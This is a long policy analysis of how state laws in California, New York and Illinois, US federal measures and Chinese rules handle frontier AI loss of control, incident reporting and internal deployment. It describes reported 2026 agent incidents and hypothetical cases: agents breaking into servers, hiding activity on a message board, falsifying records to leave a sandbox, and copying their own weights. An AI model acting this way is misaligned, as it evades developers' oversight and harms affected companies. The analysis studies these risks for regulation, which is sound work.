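California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, but legislators replaced its text before it took effect. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, though some of its duties begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

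Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can pass the threshold after its initial training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions.

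The compute threshold may exclude many capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that only three models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But the count probably misses newer models whose training compute outsiders cannot estimate. It also leaves out unreleased models and training runs in progress, both of which the state laws include.

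The revenue threshold is a bigger problem for self-improvement. A company could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and spend all its money on AI that builds AI. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety plan or tell the state about its internal models. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

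A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework covers how the developer sets danger thresholds for its models, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York could therefore reject a vague framework more easily.

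| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
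| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for these penalties.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

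- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause concerns misuse, and the evasion clause concerns loss of control. The clause on unsupervised conduct can involve either. A criminal might tell an agent to steal from banks and leave it running, or an agent might start stealing without being told to. According to a CSIS comparison of state bills, SB 53 was the first to include loss of control, and New York and Illinois later did the same.

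Read literally, the definition leaves out some misuse. If hackers use a model to write attack code but choose the targets and direct each step themselves, humans are supervising the model, so none of the three clauses applies, however much damage the attack does. California could argue that supervision by criminals is not "meaningful" oversight, and that the law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking. But the oversight clause seems to have been written for a model acting alone.

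The definition excludes smaller losses of control. Its $1 billion figure is close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate Deviation, the mildest grade on their scale, from Bounded loss of control, so nearly all Deviations fall outside the definition. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If 2,000 copies of an agent each stole $1 million from a different company, the developer could argue that these were 2,000 small incidents rather than one $2 billion theft.

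But the definition covers risks as well as actual disasters. If an agent breaks out of a test and does no damage, its developer may still learn that the same behaviour could foreseeably cause a disaster elsewhere. The developer would then have to handle that risk as set out in its framework.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 covers internal deployment much more clearly than the AI Act does, because the definition includes a company's own use of a model. A Californian company might avoid most EU duties by withdrawing access from its engineers in Dublin, but it would still have duties in California. RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

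Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York and Illinois have the same requirements.

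None of the three laws defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the computation it uses or the share of the company's work it does. Suppose five engineers use a model that runs 10,000 experiments a week and writes most of the code for its successor. This use is clearly extensive in its effect on the company's research, but would hardly count as extensive by headcount. A company could adopt the headcount measure in its framework, and California would have to show that this was unreasonable. New York's regulator could define the term in advance, because it has the power to write rules.

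The word also allows limited use before any such review. Internal use can grow gradually, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, so it may be unclear when extensive use begins.

A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws.

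California lets the company set a different "reasonable" schedule by informing the state, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to it. In all three states, the regulator receives a summary, not the underlying test results. A company that does no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise, though it may be breaking a promise in its own framework. The states will still receive regular reports on models that nobody outside the company can use. The EU's AI Office receives no equivalent reports, a gap that Kwon and Casper identified.

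### When does an escape have to be reported?

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

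The deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception. This is sensible, because companies would otherwise have to report their own safety experiments whenever a model responded deceptively.

If nobody is hurt, an escape is therefore reportable only if it involves this kind of deception or causes damage on a catastrophic scale. A model could copy its own weights to a rented server and keep running there, and its developer might have nothing to report. The laws also don't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether an accident qualifies even when someone has been injured.

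| What the escaped agent does | Is it reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|
| Disables hospital equipment and seriously injures a patient | Yes, if this counts as loss of control |
| Breaks into a company's servers and copies its files | Only if it also deceived its developer and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Posts on a website that it has permission only to read | Very unlikely |
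| Falsifies its activity records to get out of a sandbox, but staff stop it before it reaches anyone | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

SB 53 was already in force during the agent incidents of 2026. Anthropic's three break-ins would probably not have been reportable, because the models already had internet access and did not need to deceive anyone to get out. The Hugging Face attack might have been reportable. The unauthorised message board might count as deception if the agents used it to hide what they were doing, though exploiting a flaw in a sandbox does not necessarily count. The exclusion for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff. An attack on a real company is also good evidence of increased risk.

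California's deception clause still improves on the AI Act, which defines serious incidents only by the harm they cause, because it treats some behaviour as a warning even when the agent harms nobody. An early version of RAISE published by the New York State Senate went further. Under that version, a safety incident could include a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This definition would have fitted the Hugging Face attack much better because it required neither injury nor deception, but it is not in the final law.

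California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting no later than when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating. (CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, but the deadline in the enacted text is 72 hours.) In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

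### Who checks what companies report?

California's SB 53 gives the state no inspectors and no right to test a model, so the state relies mostly on companies to report honestly and on employees to speak up when companies do not. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

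The whistleblower rules are therefore important. Companies may not silence or punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

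However, the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster might be the first to see an agent copying files to an outside server, but would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of the law, but an agent's escape may not be a violation if it causes no harm.

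New York adds a registration requirement. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that gives its name, offices, main owners and contact people. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The regulator can use the statement to see which companies to watch, but developers don't have to list their models, so an unreleased research agent could be missing from it. The regulator's power to make rules may matter more, because it can require further reports, including information about what happened after an incident. RAISE has no whistleblower protections. The original bill included them, and CSIS calls their removal a missed opportunity.

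Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

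The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift away from relying only on documents that developers write themselves.

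The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to be responsible for them and given those people real power. An auditor with access to internal records could therefore find out whether anyone can pause the company's systems, which Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public documents.

But the auditor checks compliance and does not decide whether a model is safe. A company whose framework calls for action only when a model can build its successor alone can pass its audit by following that framework. The required audit also doesn't cover the law's separate section on incident reports, where a company has the most reason to stay silent.

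California moved partway towards outside verification in September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, and SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of the designated organisations.

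A developer might still want an audit, because under SB 813 it can serve as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model, although it does not settle the case. The register and criteria could also help create a supply of competent auditors before Illinois's requirement starts. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a way to decide who is qualified. CSIS notes that California's legislators added a compulsory audit to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

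### How do the state laws compare with the EU's?

CSIS compared six state bills, including SB 1047 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, with the EU's Code of Practice, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found broad agreement on how to govern a model. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks.

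CSIS found much less agreement on which models and dangers to cover. It concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. The EU's threshold for models is lower and more flexible, and the EU also counts societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and requires reports of much smaller harms.

That is a fair description of the rules for released models, but for internal deployment the comparison is closer to the reverse. The AI Act may impose broader duties on an internal model, but only if the Commission wins a series of arguments about what "placing on the market" means. The state duties are narrower, but they apply without any such argument.

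California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, which is the most direct legal response to loss of control. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement, and the laws that passed stay close to what leading companies were already doing. CSIS suggests using these laws as a model for federal legislation. The Trump administration wants federal legislation to override state AI laws.

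### Can a company be held to a standard it wrote?

A company covered by these laws sets its own danger thresholds, chooses its own safeguards and decides when a risk is low enough. The state then checks whether the company did what it said it would. Critics can fairly object that this rewards a company for promising little.

New York legislators passed a firmer version of RAISE in June 2025. It would have banned a developer from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie (2025). The final law dropped that ban, which would have let the state challenge a developer's judgement about that risk. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final law is stricter in one respect, since its casualty threshold is more than 50 people,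 compared with 100 in the earlier text published by the New York State Senate.

The best reply to the critics is that breaking a published promise now has legal consequences. Before SB 53, a company could announce that it would test every model for the ability to evade monitoring, then skip the test when a competitor got ahead. Under SB 53, skipping the test is a violation, and so is misleading the public about it. If the company weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and journalists and rivals will read them. State officials also don't have to write technical standards that may soon be outdated.

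This reply is convincing for precise promises but much less so for vague ones. The attorney general can prove that a company skipped a test it had promised, but would struggle to prove that it failed to take "appropriate steps". A company's lawyers will therefore prefer vaguer wording. The company can also amend its framework, without any state's approval, shortly before it trains a model that would have breached the old version.

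The penalties are also small for the largest developers. A first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, while the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but public embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent.

### The three cases in the three states

In the misuse case, the developer must have a published framework and must have summarised its risk assessments when it released the model. But if the criminals directed the attack on the hospital themselves, it may fall outside all three clauses of the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Even if the model worked unsupervised, the developer would normally have to report the attack only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The death of one patient might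 not be reportable, because the model was doing what its user wanted and nobody had lost control of it.

In the escape case, the state laws cover the danger more directly. They require a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from a model that evades control, and they do not exempt testing before release. The duty to report a particular escape depends on whether it injured someone, caused a catastrophe or involved deceiving the developer. An agent that openly broke into another company and copied its files might meet none of these conditions.

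In the self-improvement case, all three laws can apply to the unreleased model from the start. If the company is a large frontier developer, its framework must cover the risks of using the model internally, and it must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. From 2028, an auditor hired under Illinois law would check whether it had done both. But none of the laws requires the company to assess automated AI research specifically. An early version of RAISE, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to test whether someone could use their model to create another dangerous model, but legislators dropped that requirement too.

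The laws might also not cover the successor if the old model learned to train an equally capable one with a tenth of the computation, because the successor could then fall below 10^26 FLOP and not count as a frontier model. A California state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If the summaries showed that staff could no longer follow what the old model was doing, the states could ask questions and sue over broken promises, but none of the three laws lets them order the company to stop.

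## What has the US federal government done?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to prevent, test for or report loss of control. Several bills would require this, but Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The federal measures in effect are mainly voluntary agreements with the companies and presidential orders to federal agencies.

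### From required reports to voluntary access

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a binding federal rule. It used a Cold War law on industrial production to make developers tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. The dangers it listed included a model evading human control through deception. The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold California later adopted.

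In October 2024, a national security memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before release. Among other things, the tests were to check whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He then ordered a review of the policies agencies had adopted under it, which also put the memorandum's instructions in doubt. The institute continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

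In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, prompted by their growing ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order encourages developers to give the government early access but expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" based on their cyber capabilities. The government can then have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

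The order could help officials discover a model that is good at hacking, but it might not cover one that is poor at hacking and excellent at AI research. The 30 days are also counted back from a model's release date, and a model that never leaves the company doesn't have one. After a White House meeting with the main companies in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government has kept its rulebook private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what it asks of developers.

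### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to submit AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the bill in September 2025.

The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", any one of which meets its definition. They include a system that acts against its instructions, pursues goals its designers did not intend, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, or subverts oversight or shutdown. This is far broader than the Code of Practice's definition. For example, a customer service bot told to discuss only phone bills would qualify if it gave a customer a pasta recipe, because it would have deviated from a rule. The breadth does little harm, because the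 government would mainly use the definition to decide what to test for, and developers would not be fined every time a chatbot went off topic.

The definition of artificial superintelligence is narrower. It covers systems that have three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them: they can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, they match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and they may be able to modify or enhance themselves in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything would fall outside the definition if it could not change itself and could not easily be modified to do so.

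The bill would require the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to start a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would offer classified tests for loss of control, use as a weapon, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including of self-replication and automated AI development. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable commentary from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that the programme would give the government badly needed knowledge of what these systems can do.

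Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month, far more than the fine for a first violation of any of the state laws.

The bill also bans companies from deploying a system unless they have met these duties. The ban depends on cooperation, not test results, so a company that meets the duties could still release a model that failed every test. The ban also doesn't cover internal use, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer".

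The duty to cooperate can begin earlier than the ban, when a developer takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore ask for the weights of an unreleased research model and test them. The company might object that a purely internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires, but US courts usually read that phrase broadly. If the tests found serious risks, the department could recommend ways to contain the model but could not order the company to stop using it.

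LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill as of mid-2026 beyond its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Like any pending bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Bills that reach inside the company

The more active proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It borrows the structure of California's law, including published safety frameworks and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but differs in several ways that matter for loss of control.

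Under the bill, a developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, while the state laws refer to "extensive" internal use. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. So would the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. The bill would therefore cover many harmless escapes that the state laws miss, although its definitions, like theirs, do not include loss of control.

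The bill would also set a government standard, instead of leaving each company to set its own. A model would meet the standard if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers against it. This is an improvement in principle, but the benefits of a frontier model are almost as hard to estimate as the probability of a disaster, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of risk.

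The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could use it to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws includes a similar power.

| Bill | Main duty | Could the government stop internal use? |
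|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Submit to testing and hand over code and weights on request | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Yes, in an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | Possibly, after certain catastrophic incidents |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would revive the shutdown requirement of California's vetoed SB 1047 and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence.

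Legislators have continued to revise these proposals since the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

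Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted together, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

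### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the agent incidents with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, but the Associated Press names its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

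Each company agreed to four steps:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the process.

The accord's first step deals directly with control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text requiring companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". This describes a model's escape better than California's definition of a reportable incident does. Monitoring starts during training, so the promise applies whether or not a model is released. But none of the four steps mentions shutting a model down, automated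 AI research or a level of risk at which a company should stop.

The accord itself is unenforceable because it is voluntary and creates no penalty or regulator. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common test method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose an evaluator and decide what to show them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On legislation, the accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

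The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. A signatory that falsely claimed to have conducted audits might be sued under California's ban on misleading statements. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

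On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. The administration's term now covers even a chatbot that helps people find government websites, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that might escape human control.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

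Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due at the start of February 2027. Coordinating agencies and writing a report will not give the force power over a company's models.

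The FTC does have such powers, at least over how companies treat consumers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack apparently didn't prompt it. In late October, Crowell & Moring still counted the FTC among the regulators investigating alleged AI harms with "increasing aggressiveness".

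Federal law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could make the same argument about a broken safety promise, including one in the accord. But it would have to show that the promise misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, which would be difficult if no consumer had used the model. Ferguson is also in an awkward position, because he leads an agency that is investigating these companies while helping to write the administration's policy on them.

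### Should federal law override the states?

Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, may affect loss of control more than any of these federal programmes, because all the binding US rules are state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding federal money (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration argues that companies need one national framework to keep pace with China.

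Both Republican and Democratic governors objected to the order. Florida's Ron DeSantis argued that "an executive order can't block states", which is broadly right, since overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order could still put financial pressure on states through a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the order, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

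The White House then asked Congress, in a legislative framework of March 2026, to pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Associated Press lists the framework's main requests as protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating the public. None of these would replace the state rules on models that evade control.

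As a compromise, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would let states regulate how people use AI but bar them for three years from regulating how companies build it. That division would suit a law on hiring software, but for loss of control it would take away the states' more important power, because building AI includes training and internal use. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The country might end up with stronger rules than it has now if the FRONTIER Act's duties passed along with pre-emption, but it would have almost none if only pre-emption passed.

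Other versions would leave states more power to regulate AI. A draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would override only state rules that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). Trahan's rewritten bill would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, so a state could still add a shutdown requirement.

AI companies increasingly say they want federal rules, but they disagree about what powers the government should have. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, but under the federal framework OpenAI published in June, an evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "a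 sharply different answer". Both proposals could fairly be described as mandatory regulation, although only Anthropic's would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A power to block deployment would not cover a company's internal use of a model unless the law expressly included internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### The three cases under federal measures alone

In the misuse case, federal hacking law already applies to the criminals who attack the hospital. The developer had no federal duty to test the model or screen its users. If the developer chose to join the June 2026 programme, officials may have examined the model's hacking ability before release and warned the developer about it.

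In the escape case, prosecutors would have a harder time finding anyone to charge. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and here no person intended the break-in. If the developer signed the accord, it has broken the promise it made in the first step, but it owes no fine and does not have to report the incident to a federal agency. The company whose servers the agent entered could sue for damages under ordinary state law.

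In the self-improvement case, the developer can let its model build a successor without telling the federal government. The June order provides for voluntary access before release, but the developer may never release the successor. A signatory of the accord should monitor the successor's alignment during training, but the accord does not specify whether people must do this, so the company could also leave the monitoring to the old model.

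## How do China's rules treat loss of control?

China has more binding rules on AI than the US federal government, but no general AI law. Its regulators issue separate rules for particular services, such as chatbots and AI companions, and none of the existing rules is mainly about systems escaping human control. Loss of control comes up mostly in official guidance, speeches and research, which companies can ignore without breaking the law.

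The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. It also guides TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. The CAC can keep a product off the market, while a TC260 framework is only advice until a regulator makes it binding.

### Rules for services offered to the public

The most important binding rules for large models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Their stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, unofficial translation). The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as a response to the risks of public-facing services, particularly those from content. Generated content must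 follow "core socialist values" and must not disrupt the economic or social order (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*).

If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the CAC has used this process to vet chatbots before public launch. No US state has a comparable check before release. But Chinese officials use the process much more to check what a model will say than what it might do.

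Article 2 of the measures excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company in Hangzhou could therefore use an unreleased model to write most of the next model's code for a year without having any obligations to the CAC under the measures. The exclusion is much clearer than the EU's exemption for research before release, because it covers private use as well as research.

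The measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A regulator might stretch this duty to cover attack code that an agent writes for its own purposes. The duty would be harder to apply to an agent that used a stolen password, because the problem there is the agent's action and not the text it produced.

A national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for these services and has applied since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it when they prepare a filing. Its forerunner, a 2024 TC260 document, required providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This kind of test only checks answers, so an agent could pass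 it and still break into another company's servers.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion about the whole group of standards. Its *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging risks from the most advanced models.

China's newest binding AI rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI services offered to the public that simulate human personality traits and provide sustained emotional interaction, according to Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave the interaction, as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports. This protects people from becoming dependent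 on a chatbot, but it has little to do with shutting one down, because the system keeps running after a user leaves.

The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before these rules took effect. No Chinese rule on loss of control has prompted a similar response from companies.

### Two rules that reach further

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the changes include higher fines, a wider reach outside China and a new Article 20 on AI. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) explains that under Article 20, the state supports AI research and promotes infrastructure construction.

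Sources disagree about the legal effect of the new Article 20. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the amendment as mandating ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as a signal of political attention that creates no new legal requirements. Concordia AI's reading fits better, because the article lists tasks for the state and sets no test, deadline or penalty for companies that develop AI.

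The rest of the law is more useful against an escaped agent because it bans breaking into other people's networks and requires network operators to respond to intrusions. Under separate CAC rules in force since November 2025, operators must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, compared with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The duty to report depends on how much damage an incident does, so an agent that leaves its sandbox and harms nobody would be as hard to fit into these rules as into the EU's definition of a serious incident.

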